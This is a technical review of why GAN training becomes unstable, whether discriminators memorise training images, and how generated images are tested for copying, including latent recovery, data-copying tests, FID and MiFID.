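Brock and colleagues also considered whether memorising could explain the instability of BigGAN's training. For each layer of the discriminator, they tracked how much it could stretch its input at most (the largest singular value of its parameter matrix). This value repeatedly jumped and then slowly subsided. They propose the following explanation:

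1. The discriminator memorises nearly all the training images and confidently classifies them as real. Their loss is then zero and so is the gradient, so they no longer affect the discriminator's parameters.
2. The generator keeps changing, so some of its images still produce a gradient. These gradients all push the discriminator's scores down.
3. The same parameters score both kinds of image, so the scores of the training images gradually fall too.
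4. Eventually the discriminator misclassifies many training images. These produce a large gradient in the opposite direction, and the discriminator's parameters change abruptly.

If this explanation is right, it should help to use a loss that still produces a gradient when the discriminator is confident and correct. The Wasserstein loss does this, but BigGAN trained with it was stable for only a few thousand iterations. As a compromise, Brock and colleagues then raised the score at which the hinge loss stops producing a gradient. Raising it up to threefold neither prevented collapse nor reduced the jumps, and raising it further made training unstable.

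Using a smaller discriminator or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made the results worse, although both should have helped by making memorising harder. In one run, dropout did prevent collapse, but the Inception Score, a measure of image quality for which higher is better, reached only 70, compared with about 99 for BigGAN normally. A penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's score also kept training stable at the recommended strength, but it lowered the Inception Score by 45%. At a tenth of that strength, it still lowered the Inception Score by 20%.

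Brock and colleagues found the same 50–55% accuracy on validation images regardless of regularisation, and training did not collapse when the regularisation was strong enough. If the discriminators they tested included some from these stable runs, then a discriminator can memorise its training images without causing a collapse.

Further experiments showed that the generator depends on a discriminator that keeps learning. Brock and colleagues took both networks from shortly before a collapse and froze one while training the other. When they froze the generator, the discriminator stayed stable and its loss slowly fell towards zero. When they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed immediately and the discriminator's loss rose above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3. Under the hinge loss, this suggests that the discriminator was giving worthless images scores in the hundreds, although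 a training photograph needs a score of only 1 to add no loss. The discriminator's scores can therefore be badly wrong for images unlike those it has recently trained on. In normal training, it would soon receive such images and learn to reject them.

Reducing the discriminator's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also led to immediate collapse. Reducing the generator's learning rate could delay collapse by more than 100,000 iterations, but the images stopped improving. Memorising may still contribute to the jumps, but that explanation is unconfirmed because the remedies failed. Brock and colleagues attribute the instability to the interaction between the two networks.

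### Does more data prevent the collapse?

Brock and colleagues also trained BigGAN on 292 million images from JFT-300M, a Google collection more than 200 times the size of ImageNet. Those runs stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations without the heavy regularisation that ImageNet required. Enlarging the networks kept improving the images beyond the point where it had stopped helping on ImageNet.

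The discriminator had much less opportunity to memorise this collection than ImageNet because it received each photograph far fewer times, though this does not prove that it could no longer memorise its training data. In the forum discussion, one commenter estimated that even 500,000 iterations would amount to only about 3.4 passes through the collection. The equivalent figure for ImageNet is about 280 passes, since the full model collapsed after about 165,000 iterations with batches of 2,048 images. Both figures double if one counts two discriminator updates per iteration, as in the ImageNet runs.

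However, Brock and colleagues report no comparison of training and validation images for JFT-300M, so nobody knows whether the discriminator trained on it overfitted less. JFT-300M is also more varied than ImageNet, with 8,500 categories and many images that show several objects. This variety could have kept the discriminator's loss from approaching zero even if memorising played no part.

*GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned* describes a similar result from Tensorfork, an informal group that trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on about 110 million images from several collections. Both models trained stably, but StyleGAN2 produced mostly "suggestive blobs", and the BigGAN run contained a software error and was far from finished. The runs are therefore weak evidence about what happens once a discriminator becomes good at its task. The essay nevertheless argues that GANs are unstable because their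 models and datasets are too small, which makes memorising possible.

Later work shows that a large dataset isn't enough to make training stable. In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained a GAN with a billion parameters on billions of captioned images from the web. Simply enlarging StyleGAN2 made training unstable, and it became stable only after they redesigned and carefully tuned both networks.

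A larger dataset is not always necessary either. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) reliably trained GANs of four sizes on ImageNet using transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Larger networks had tended to diverge because each update changed their output too much, so Hyun and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion to the network's width. They also found that enlarging the discriminator improved the images more than enlarging the generator did, which fits BigGAN's poor results with smaller discriminators.

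In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) identify a cause of instability unrelated to memorising. The usual GAN objective does not specify which latent vector should produce which image, so the generator can keep changing the assignment without improving its images. On ImageNet, their transformer GANs diverged without an additional loss to discourage this, and FID was still above 170 after 20 passes through the data. Adding the loss brought FID down to about 54 after the same number of passes. They kept the dataset the same, so the change to the generator's objective made training stable.

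## If the discriminator memorises, must the generator copy?

GAN theory gives a reason to expect that the generator must copy. Training can only average over the $n$ available images, which in effect replaces $p_{\text{data}}$ with the empirical distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof for networks of unlimited capacity then implies that the ideal generator produces only the $n$ training images, each equally often.

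Against an unlimited discriminator, a generator that copies the training set does better on the GAN objective than one that has learned the true distribution perfectly. Suppose a generator has learned the true distribution and none of its images is identical to a training image. The discriminator could score every training image 1 and everything else 0, so the objective would be $\log 1 + \log 1 = 0$, which is its highest possible value and the worst result for a generator. If the generator instead copies the training set, no discriminator can separate copies from originals. The best the discriminator can do is score everything 0.5, which gives an objective of $-\log 4$, the lowest value any generator can reach against an optimal discriminator.

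*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that using the Wasserstein distance does not remove the problem. Its example is a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, scaled so that a typical point lies about 1 unit from the centre. The Wasserstein distance between this distribution and a sample from it is at least 1.1, unless the sample grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A generator that copied the sample would be at distance 0 from that sample.

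*Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs* (Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow, 2018) frames the argument in terms of equilibrium, a state in which neither network can do better by changing alone. As long as the generated images differ from the training images, a complex enough discriminator can tell them apart, so the generator can still gain by changing. Training can therefore reach equilibrium only when the generator at least approximately reproduces the training set.

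However, an equilibrium need not exist. Arora and colleagues compare the GAN game to rock-paper-scissors, where every fixed choice loses to some other choice. According to *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020), there is an equilibrium if the generator can match the observed samples exactly, but some GAN games have none if it can't. A generator that can't copy the whole training set may therefore have no equilibrium to reach. Arora and colleagues also point out that ordinary training may not find an equilibrium even where one exists.

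### Discriminators of limited size

The argument for copying also assumes a discriminator with no limit on its capacity. To find out what happens when the discriminator has only $p$ parameters, Arora and colleagues define the neural net distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$:

$$d(\mu, \nu) = \sup_{D} \left| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \nu}[D(x)] \right|$$

This is the largest difference in average score that any discriminator of the given size can produce. They prove that the distance between the real distribution and a training set of $m$ images is very probably at most $\varepsilon$ once $m$ exceeds roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ times a constant and a logarithmic factor. This holds because discriminators with nearly the same parameters give nearly the same scores, so a limited size allows only a limited number of different discriminators. A large enough training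 set is representative for all of them at once.

A generator could therefore produce only those $m$ images, and no discriminator of that size could distinguish its output from the real distribution by more than $\varepsilon$. Giving the discriminator more real images would not help, because the limit comes from its size.

*Synthetic Data Generators* (Bousquet, Livni and Moran, 2019) gives an example in which the discriminators are all the music experts in the world, and a program "generates" jazz by replaying tunes from its training set. There are at most 7 billion experts, so a fairly small training set can represent the genre for every one of them. With about 2,000 tunes, the program would very likely pass without composing anything, because no expert's approval rate for the replayed tunes would differ by more than 10 percentage points from their approval rate for jazz in general.

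In a simple experiment in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), the variety of generated images grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator and then levelled off, which fits this theory. But a generator with low variety need not be copying its training images. Thanh-Tung and colleagues cite related experiments in which GANs produced several times as many distinct images as they had trained on. Low variety may also be avoidable, since *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues that a discriminator designed for a particular family of generators can in principle detect missing variety.

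Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, see the same insensitivity as an advantage. If a discriminator can hardly distinguish the training set from the real distribution, a generator that copies and a generator that has learned the real distribution get nearly the same score. Arora and colleagues were concerned that copying therefore goes unpenalised. But the discriminator also doesn't penalise a generator for having learned the real distribution, whereas an unlimited discriminator would push that generator towards the training images.

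Where the theorem applies, it also limits discriminator overfitting to $\varepsilon$, because the neural net distance between the real distribution and the training set is the largest generalisation gap that a discriminator of that size can have. The theorem does not apply to BigGAN, whose discriminator has 88 million parameters and was trained on about 1.2 million photographs. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the theorem would require 8.8 billion photographs, even without the constant and the logarithm.

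### Generalising first and copying later

Yang and E also show how a GAN could generalise for a while and start to copy only later. Their model has no generator network. Instead, it has a probability density $p_t$, which can give any probability to any possible image and which changes with the training time $t$. The discriminator is a weighted combination of fixed random features, so training changes only the weights, and a penalty keeps these small. The discriminator is always at its optimum for the current density. The density then changes according to

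$$\frac{dp_t}{dt} = k * (P^{(n)} - p_t)$$

Here $P^{(n)}$ is the empirical distribution of the $n$ training images, and $k$ measures how similar two images are in the discriminator's features. The star means that $k$ smooths the difference between the two distributions, so each training image raises the probability of similar images as well as its own.

Yang and E prove that, with high probability, the Wasserstein distance between $p_t$ and the real distribution is at most

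$$\sqrt{d}\left(\frac{A}{\sqrt{t}} + \frac{B\,t}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values in an image, $A$ measures how far the starting density is from the real one, and $B$ grows very slowly with $d$, like $\sqrt{\log d}$. The term with $A$ is the training error, which shrinks as training goes on. The term with $B$ is the gap that arises because the model has only $n$ images to learn from, and it grows in proportion to training time.

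Early on, the training error falls faster than the gap grows, and later the reverse is true. Setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives the best time to stop:

$$t = \left(\frac{A\sqrt{n}}{2B}\right)^{2/3}$$

For a given $A$, this is of order $(n/\log d)^{1/3}$. Substituting it into the bound gives an error that shrinks like $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many images and four times as much training time. That is slow, but the error of a method that has to work for every possible distribution shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. Halving that error takes $2^d$ times as many images, and $d$ is 3,072 even for the small images in CIFAR-10.

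The bound is useful for this rate, but not as a guarantee for real photographs. If colour values run from 0 to 1, no two images can be more than $\sqrt{d}$ apart, so the bound is uninformative once the expression in brackets reaches 1. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a 95% probability, the expression is about $0.84\,A^{2/3}$ at the best stopping time. If training started from a uniform density and real images filled a quarter of the space of possible images, $A$ would be at least 1.7 and the expression at least 1.2. Real photographs fill far less of that space, which makes $A$ much larger.

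If training never stops, the model's density converges to the empirical distribution, so the model eventually copies the training images. How long this takes depends on the discriminator. One can split the mismatch between the density and the training set into patterns that each shrink like $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ reflects how strongly the discriminator's features respond to that pattern. At $t = 5$, a pattern with $\lambda = 1$ has shrunk to less than 1% of its original size, while one with $\lambda = 0.001$ has hardly changed. Broad features of the data usually have a large $\lambda$, and the fine detail that distinguishes a training image from its neighbours has a small one.

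Yang and E obtain a similar result when the density and the discriminator learn at the same pace and the penalty on the discriminator is weaker. The gap then grows faster, like $t^{3/2}$, and the best achievable error shrinks like $n^{-1/8}$, but the model still copies in the end.

For a GAN with an actual generator network, Yang and E have only a heuristic argument. The generator's gradient from $n$ training images differs by order $1/\sqrt{n}$ from its gradient with unlimited data. If these differences add up over time, the gap should again grow like $t/\sqrt{n}$. But their proof relies on the simple shape of the loss in their model, and the loss of a real generator is much more irregular. In a simpler model without a discriminator, Yang and E's *Generalization and Memorization* (2021) found that training first approached the real distribution and then either copied the samples or diverged.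 Diffusion models can also generalise before they memorise, according to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) and *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026).

### Copying as something the generator has to learn

Unlike the density in Yang and E's model, a generator network has to turn latent vectors into images. The training program draws new latent vectors for every batch, so the generator almost never receives the same one twice. To copy reliably, it has to produce training images from latent vectors it has never received. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore treat memorising as a learning task, with latent vectors as the examples. A generator could succeed on the latent vectors it trained on and fail on new ones, just as a classifier can fail on new images.

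Suppose that a generator has learned to reproduce $m_{\text{data}}$ training images from $m_{\text{latent}}$ latent vectors. Nagarajan and colleagues ask how well one can guarantee that it will also copy when it receives new latent vectors. For a standard type of guarantee, which has to hold for every generator that training might produce, they prove that the margin of error is at least of order

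$$\frac{m_{\text{data}}}{m_{\text{latent}}}$$

apart from a smaller correction. The number of latent vectors therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the number of training images. By contrast, they expect that a generator can learn to produce realistic new images from a number of latent vectors that does not depend on the size of the training set. This would make copying the harder task. However, the theorem limits only what one can guarantee. A generator might still copy in cases that no such guarantee covers.

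Nagarajan and colleagues tested the idea on seven regularly arranged points instead of images. They fixed a set of latent vectors and trained a GAN using only these until it reproduced the seven points, then gave it new latent vectors. When the fixed set was small, the new outputs formed a single blob that covered all seven points. With a larger set they formed a ring, and with about 50,000 latent vectors they fell on the seven points.

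That is about 7,100 latent vectors per point, though Nagarajan and colleagues put it at roughly 5,000. They suggest that memorising 50,000 images might require as many as $10^8$ latent vectors. Multiplying 50,000 by 5,000 gives $2.5 \times 10^8$, and multiplying it by 7,100 gives about $3.6 \times 10^8$, so their estimate is low by a factor of between two and four. A more serious problem is that they assume the rate for seven points also holds for tens of thousands of photographs and a much larger network, and the experiment provides no evidence for that.

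If the rate held, it would help explain why BigGAN did not reproduce ImageNet. In 165,000 iterations with batches of 2,048, BigGAN's generator received about 340 million latent vectors. Copying all 1.2 million photographs would take about 8.6 billion, or 25 times as many, but copying a collection of 1,000 would take only 7 million. The calculation applies only to a generator that copies from nearly every latent vector, so it does not rule out that a generator trained on a large collection copies a few of the images.

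*Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* shows that GANs can copy real images when the task is easier. It used 12,800 images from each of three collections, gave the generator one fixed latent vector per image, and reduced randomness further with batches of up to 3,200 images. The table shows the average pixel difference between a generated image and the closest training image, on a scale from 0 to 255.

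| Collection | Fixed latent vectors, batches of 3,200 | Fixed latent vectors, batches of 50 | Noisy latent vectors, batches of 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.6 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 28.3 | 34.4 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 6.4 | 32.8 | 35.6 |

Generators trained with fixed latent vectors and large batches produced images nearly indistinguishable from training images. The differences between each training image and the closest generated image were about as small, so the generators had covered almost the whole training set. Adding random noise to the latent vectors during training largely prevented copying on CIFAR-10 and FFHQ.

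These generators learned about the training images only through the discriminator. Bousquet and colleagues suggest that this "masked" access might help a generator avoid memorising, but warn that information could still leak through the discriminator's feedback. In this experiment, enough leaked for the generators to reproduce thousands of images. Learning indirectly therefore does not by itself prevent copying, contrary to what Goodfellow's tutorial implied.

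*Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* measured copying from the latent vectors used in training, while Nagarajan and colleagues measured it from new ones. This difference may explain why that paper's batch-size result seems to contradict the experiment with seven points, in which larger batches reduced copying. Large batches may help a generator fit the latent vectors it receives in training but make it less likely to copy when given new ones. Users of a finished generator normally draw new latent vectors, so the large-batch result may overstate how often they would get copies.

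### When the gradients do not lead to the training images

Even a generator that is able to copy needs gradients that lead it towards the training images. A discriminator that memorised those images completely, like a lookup table, would not provide any. It would score a generated image and every slightly altered version of it 0, so no small change to the generator would raise the score.

A neural network's score has to rise somewhere between a generated image and a training image. Thanh-Tung and colleagues argue that an overfitted discriminator pulls the generator towards individual training images rather than towards the real distribution, but that this pull can be very uneven. The score may be almost flat around most images and extremely steep in a few places. Because each generator update averages the gradients over a batch, a single image can dominate it. For example, if 63 images have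 gradients of size 0.05 and one has a gradient of size 5, the 63 small gradients add up to at most 3.15. The update then moves many generated images in the direction that raises the score of one of them. Thanh-Tung and colleagues see this as a cause of mode collapse. The generator might end up producing many images close to one training image while missing most of the others.

In experiments on small datasets, the discriminator's guidance also deteriorated. In *MS$^3$D* (2024), the discriminator's gradients at first covered more and more separate regions but later gathered in fewer of them, which may give the generator only fragmented guidance. In the StyleGAN2 runs of Karras and colleagues, the gradients became too simple to guide the generator, and training began to diverge. On the theoretical argument, more training should have brought the generated faces closer to the training faces.

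A discriminator can therefore overfit without the generator copying training images. In another example, the discriminators in Adlam and colleagues' GANs failed on test images, but the generators showed no sign of overfitting.

It is less clear whether copying requires discriminator overfitting. According to Arora and colleagues' theorem, a generator could copy a large training set while a small discriminator gave training and held-out images almost the same average score. The theorem shows that the discriminator would not detect such a generator, but it does not show that training would produce one. The GANs that copied 12,800 images do not settle the question either, because *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* examined only the generators. An answer would require repeating that experiment and comparing the discriminator's scores for training and held-out images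 as the copies appear.

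## How can one tell whether a generated image reflects a training image?

The most direct method is to compare a generated image with every training image and find the closest match. But two portraits can be similar simply because both are portraits, so a close match is evidence of copying only if it is closer than one would expect for a new image from the same source as the training images. The result also depends on how one measures distance and on whether one examines a few generated images or a large sample.

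### The closest training image

A nearest-neighbour check computes the distance from a generated image to each training image and shows the closest ones beside it. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016) used the sum of the absolute differences instead. The nearest training images in that paper did not resemble the generated ones, which is evidence against exact copying.

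Pixel distances can easily be misleading. Suppose a training image is a row of six pixels with brightness values 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, and a generated image is a copy shifted by one pixel, with values 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0. They differ by 9 at two pixels, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{81 + 81}$, or about 12.7. A completely black row differs from the generated image by 9 at only one pixel, so its distance is 9. If the training set also contained the black row, a search for the nearest neighbour would pick it instead of the original.

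Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, demonstrated the same problem with photographs. They cropped a 28-by-28-pixel window from each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then cropped again with the window shifted diagonally by one to four pixels. In their examples, a shift of only two pixels changed the nearest neighbour, although the image looked almost the same. Such a change becomes more likely as the training set grows, because there are more wrong candidates. A generator that stored slightly altered training images would therefore pass the check, which Theis and colleagues call "unfit to detect any but the starkest forms of overfitting".

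*Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) showed with faces that mirroring an image also defeats the check. Developers often mirror training images at random for variety, so a generator could learn a mirrored copy that the check would miss. *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020), which concerns a type of model closely related to diffusion models, therefore included mirrored training images in its search.

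That search also compared features instead of pixels. Features are the values that an existing image-recognition network computes from an image, and they usually change less than the pixels when an object moves slightly. However, they reflect what the network learned to recognise, so two different photographs of the same breed of dog may have very similar features, and a face copied onto a new background may not match its original.

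The better distance measure depends on the images. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* found that pixel distance worked well for celebrity faces, probably because they were centred and aligned, but was uninformative for CIFAR-10, where it used a classifier's features instead. Theis and colleagues recommend using distances that match human perception and showing more than one neighbour.

### What BigGAN's pictures can show

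BigGAN's discriminator had memorised its training images, so Brock and colleagues checked whether the generator had too. Within each category, they searched for the training images nearest to the generated ones, using pixel distance and the features of two recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. These neighbours were visibly different from the generated images. Using several distances makes it less likely that a shift or a crop concealed a copy.

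The paper shows neighbours for five generated images. If half of BigGAN's images were copies, five randomly chosen images would include no copies only about 3% of the time, so the pictures are good evidence that it does not usually copy. But if 1% were copies, five images would include no copies 95% of the time. At that rate, one would need about 300 images for a 95% chance of finding at least one copy.

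Brock and colleagues also show interpolations, which they made by moving from one latent vector to another in small steps and generating an image at each step. *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* explains that an overfitted generator might jump abruptly between images in such a sequence, or produce meaningless images in between. BigGAN's images changed smoothly. When Brock and colleagues changed the category but kept the latent vector, the pose often stayed the same.

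*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2020) turned this into a measurement. Suppose two generated images are 10 units apart, and the path between their latent vectors is divided into ten equal steps. With a smooth generator, the image changes by 1 unit at each step. With a generator that had memorised the two images, it might change by 0.1 units in nine of the steps and by 9.1 in the other. The total is 10 in both cases, so one must look at the largest step to tell the generators apart. Thanh-Tung and Tran found that in one of their GANs trained on MNIST, runs of almost identical digits alternated with sudden jumps, which they interpret as memorisation.

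Smooth interpolation is weaker evidence against copying than it appears, because a smooth path can pass through an exact copy of a training image. BigGAN's interpolations show that it can produce images between the endpoints, but they don't show that all its images are new.

### Searching the generator for a known image

Webster and colleagues reverse the nearest-neighbour check. They start from a real image and look for the closest image that the generator can produce. This method, latent recovery, works as follows:

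1. Divide the real images into a training set and a held-out set, and train the generator on the training set.
2. Choose a real image $y$ and a random latent vector $z$. Generate the image $G(z)$ and calculate the error, $\|G(z) - y\|^2$, which is the squared Euclidean distance between the two images.
3. Calculate how the error would change with each number in $z$, and adjust $z$ to reduce it. The generator's parameters stay fixed. About 50 rounds are usually enough.
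4. Record the error that remains, and repeat the search for many training and held-out images.

A low error alone does not indicate memorisation, because a good generator can come close to many faces it has never trained on. What matters is whether the errors are lower for training images than for held-out ones. Webster and colleagues therefore calculate

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{median error (held-out)} - \text{median error (training)}}{\text{median error (held-out)}}$$

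A gap of 0 means the generator rebuilds both groups equally well, and a gap close to 1 means it rebuilds training images almost perfectly by comparison. Webster and colleagues treat a gap above 10% as a sign of overfitting. They also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce such a large difference between the two sets of errors, and consider overfitting detected if that probability is below 1%.

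They compared three kinds of model on celebrity faces. Pure GANs learn only through a discriminator. CycleGAN translates images between two groups, such as summer and winter landscapes. It trains with discriminators but also has to recover each original image after translating it there and back. GLO (generative latent optimisation) has no discriminator. It assigns each training image a fixed latent vector and trains the generator to reproduce the image from that vector.

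| Model | Training images | Median error, training | Median error, held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN (pure GAN) | 26,000 | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 1.8% |
| Progressive GAN (pure GAN) | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 2.2% |
| CycleGAN | 256 | 0.0090 | 0.0172 | 47.5% |
| CycleGAN | 4,096 | 0.0064 | 0.0087 | 26.2% |
| GLO | 128 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | 97.0% |
| GLO | 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0081 | 75.9% |
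| GLO | 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 17.5% |
| GLO | 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 3.7% |

The CycleGAN errors come from translating each image to the other domain and back, not from a latent search, so only CycleGAN's gaps can be compared with those of the other models.

Webster and colleagues conclude that overfitting is undetectable in pure GANs but detectable in models that also learn to reconstruct images. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because the size of the training set could explain the difference between GLO and the GANs. The team could not train good pure GANs on small datasets, so they trained all of theirs on at least 26,000 faces, and GLO showed no detectable overfitting with that many faces either.

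In the published version of the paper, Webster and colleagues made a closer comparison by training an autoencoder on 8,192 faces, once without a discriminator and once with one. The gap was 76% without the discriminator and 16% with it. But the version with a discriminator rebuilt held-out faces less accurately (an error of 0.088 against 0.033) and training faces much less accurately (0.074 against 0.008). Its gap was smaller because it fit the training faces less closely.

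A high error can also mean that the search failed. Webster and colleagues checked for this by searching for images the generator had produced, which must have an exact match. The search recovered none of these images for one GAN trained on bedrooms, so they left that GAN out. For another GAN, the search came reasonably close to only 68% of training images on the first attempt, but to 98% when they restarted it from ten different latent vectors. Conversely, a search may succeed with a latent vector that random sampling would almost never produce, so a user might never obtain the image.

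Latent recovery is also poor at detecting rare copies. The median error hardly changes if a generator reproduces only a few training images. With 2,000 images in each group, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reaches significance at the 1% level only if the share of images below some error value differs between the groups by at least about 5 percentage points. The test would usually miss a generator that could reproduce 1% of its training images exactly.

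A generator can reveal something about its training data without reproducing an image. Webster and colleagues could clearly recognise the Eiffel Tower in the output of a GAN trained on photographs of towers. When they used Progressive GAN to fill in or sharpen altered training photographs of faces, however, the results had the right pose and features but looked like different people.

### Are generated images closer than new ones would be?

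*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) adds the held-out comparison to the nearest-neighbour check. The test measures the distance from each generated image and each held-out image to the nearest training image, then calculates the share of generated and held-out pairs in which the generated image is farther away. If the generator has learned the real distribution, this share should be half. A much lower share suggests copying, and a much higher one suggests that the generated images are unlike real ones.

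As an example, suppose that one number describes each image and that the training images are at 10, 20 and 30.

| Group | Positions | Distances to the nearest training image |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | 14, 25, 37, 39 | 4, 5, 7, 9 |
| Generated images | 11, 18, 33, 36 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |

There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one generated and one held-out image. The generated image is farther away in only two of them, where its distance is 6 and the held-out image's distance is 4 or 5. The share is 2/16, or 12.5%, well below one half.

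To decide whether chance could explain such a result, Meehan and colleagues convert the number of pairs, $U$, into a standard score:

$$Z = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of generated images and $n$ the number of held-out images. In the example, $Z$ is $(2 - 8)/\sqrt{12}$, or about −1.7, but the formula needs more than 20 images per group, and the example has only four. With 50 images in each group and the same share of 12.5%, $Z$ would be about −6.5, which would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

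Copying can still go undetected if a generator copies some kinds of image and produces distorted versions of others, because the small and large distances cancel out. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the images into clusters of similar images, calculate $Z$ in each cluster and average the results. In one model of handwritten digits, $Z$ was −8.5 in one cluster and +3.3 in another.

Clustering helps only if the clusters match the places where the generator copies. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* points out that a generator could copy in regions too complicated for the clustering method to find. In its example, the points form two interlocking half-moons, and the generator copies some training points while spreading other output too widely. These effects average out, so the copying is hard to detect with the test by Meehan and colleagues. The paper proposes another test that is guaranteed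 to detect such copying, given enough data.

Meehan and colleagues also tested BigGAN on three ImageNet categories: coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. They varied its truncation threshold, which excludes extreme values from the latent vector, improving image quality but reducing variety. At all but the highest thresholds, the generated images were closer to the training photographs than held-out photographs were.

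This is consistent with the nearest-neighbour pictures, because images can be slightly closer than expected without any being a recognisable copy. The closeness may also come from truncation rather than copying. Truncation makes BigGAN produce more typical images, and a typical image of a cup of coffee is close to many photographs of coffee, whether or not they were in the training set. Measuring the distance to a second set of held-out photographs would help separate the two explanations, because copying would bring the generated images closer only to the training set.

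The test also had little data, with only 50 held-out photographs per category, enough for three clusters. In the two clusters that Meehan and colleagues present as examples of copying, $Z$ was −1.46 and −1.00. Without any copying, $Z$ would be −1.46 or lower about 7% of the time by chance.

### Why a generator that copies gets a good FID

FID compares only the mean and spread of image features, which are almost the same for a training set and a test set from the same source. A generator that copies the training set therefore gets a very good score, while small faults in a GAN's new images worsen the GAN's score.

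A generator that copies its training images can get a good FID even when FID is calculated against held-out images. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) showed this on CIFAR-10. The paper's GAN had an FID of 38.6 against the test images, where lower is better, while the training set itself, treated as a generator's output, scored 5.63. On small ImageNet images, memorising 1,024 photographs was enough to get a better FID than a well-trained GAN.

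The reason applies to other scores besides FID. If a score can be estimated accurately from 1,000 generated images, it can't depend much on whether the generator has a million different images or an unlimited number. A random sample of 1,000 from a million images contains few repeats or none, so it looks like a sample from a generator that never repeats itself. To detect that a generator is replaying a fixed collection, a test needs enough images for the repeats to affect its result.

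FID can also conceal copying in practice. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, describe a public competition to generate pictures of dogs, with prizes for the best teams. The 924 teams had 20,579 training photographs and sent in more than 11,000 entries. Expecting some teams to copy, the organisers multiplied FID by a penalty:

$$\text{MiFID} = m \times \text{FID}, \qquad m = \begin{cases} 1/(s + \epsilon) & \text{if } s < \tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

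Here $s$ is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest training image, measured by the angle between their features. It is close to 0 when the images are nearly identical. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\tau$ is the threshold below which the penalty applies. If $\tau$ is 0.2, an entry with an FID of 10 and an $s$ of 0.05 gets a MiFID of about 200, while an entry with an FID of 40 and an $s$ of 0.3 is not penalized and gets a MiFID of 40.

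Some teams lightly cropped or blended the training photographs, and others passed them through an autoencoder. The most sophisticated method was a "memorization GAN". Its makers first trained the discriminator only on training images, so that it learned to recognise them. They then froze it and trained the generator against it, with a separate fixed input for each training image. The generator learned to reproduce the photographs and got one of the best scores, but the organisers banned the method after a long debate. In this case, a discriminator that had memorised its training images did lead the generator to copy them, although the makers had designed the procedure to do this.

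The penalty could not identify every dishonest entry. Bai and colleagues chose the threshold after the competition had closed to entries, so that it would separate honest entries from dishonest ones as well as possible. They still had to inspect the code of the top 1,000 entries by hand and let teams appeal. They recommend MiFID as a quick way to screen competition entries, not as a general replacement for FID.

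Among 500 entries that had not cheated, the correlation between FID and $s$ was above 0.95, so models with better FIDs also produced images closer to the training photographs. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that unintentional memorisation is serious and possibly widespread. They acknowledge that better models should produce images closer to real ones anyway, but note that the correlation remained high among the top 100 entries, whose quality people could barely tell apart. However, they did not measure how close held-out dog photographs were to the training set, so the correlation may show only that better models produce more realistic dogs, rather than that they memorise training images.

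The choice of features also affects such scores. The organisers calculated a public score with the Inception network and a private score with NASNet. Only one entry ranked in the top five by FID with both networks.

### Training a new discriminator as a judge

Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz propose a score that a generator can't win by memorising its training set. A neural network divergence measures how well a newly trained network can tell generated images from real ones. The steps are:

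1. Keep back a set of real images that the generator never trains on.
2. Generate a very large number of images, 25 million in their experiments.
3. Train a new critic from scratch to give high scores to the held-out images and low scores to the generated ones.
4. Use the difference between the average scores as the result. A lower value is better, because it means that the critic could hardly separate the two groups.

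The method uses the critic's overfitting to detect memorisation. If a generator only reproduces 50,000 training images, the critic sees the same images repeatedly and can memorise them and score them low. It cannot do this when a generator keeps producing new images. On CIFAR-10, the GAN scored 12.9 and the memorised training set 14.7, where lower is better, whereas FID ranked the training set ahead. On small ImageNet images, even a million memorised photographs did not beat the GAN.

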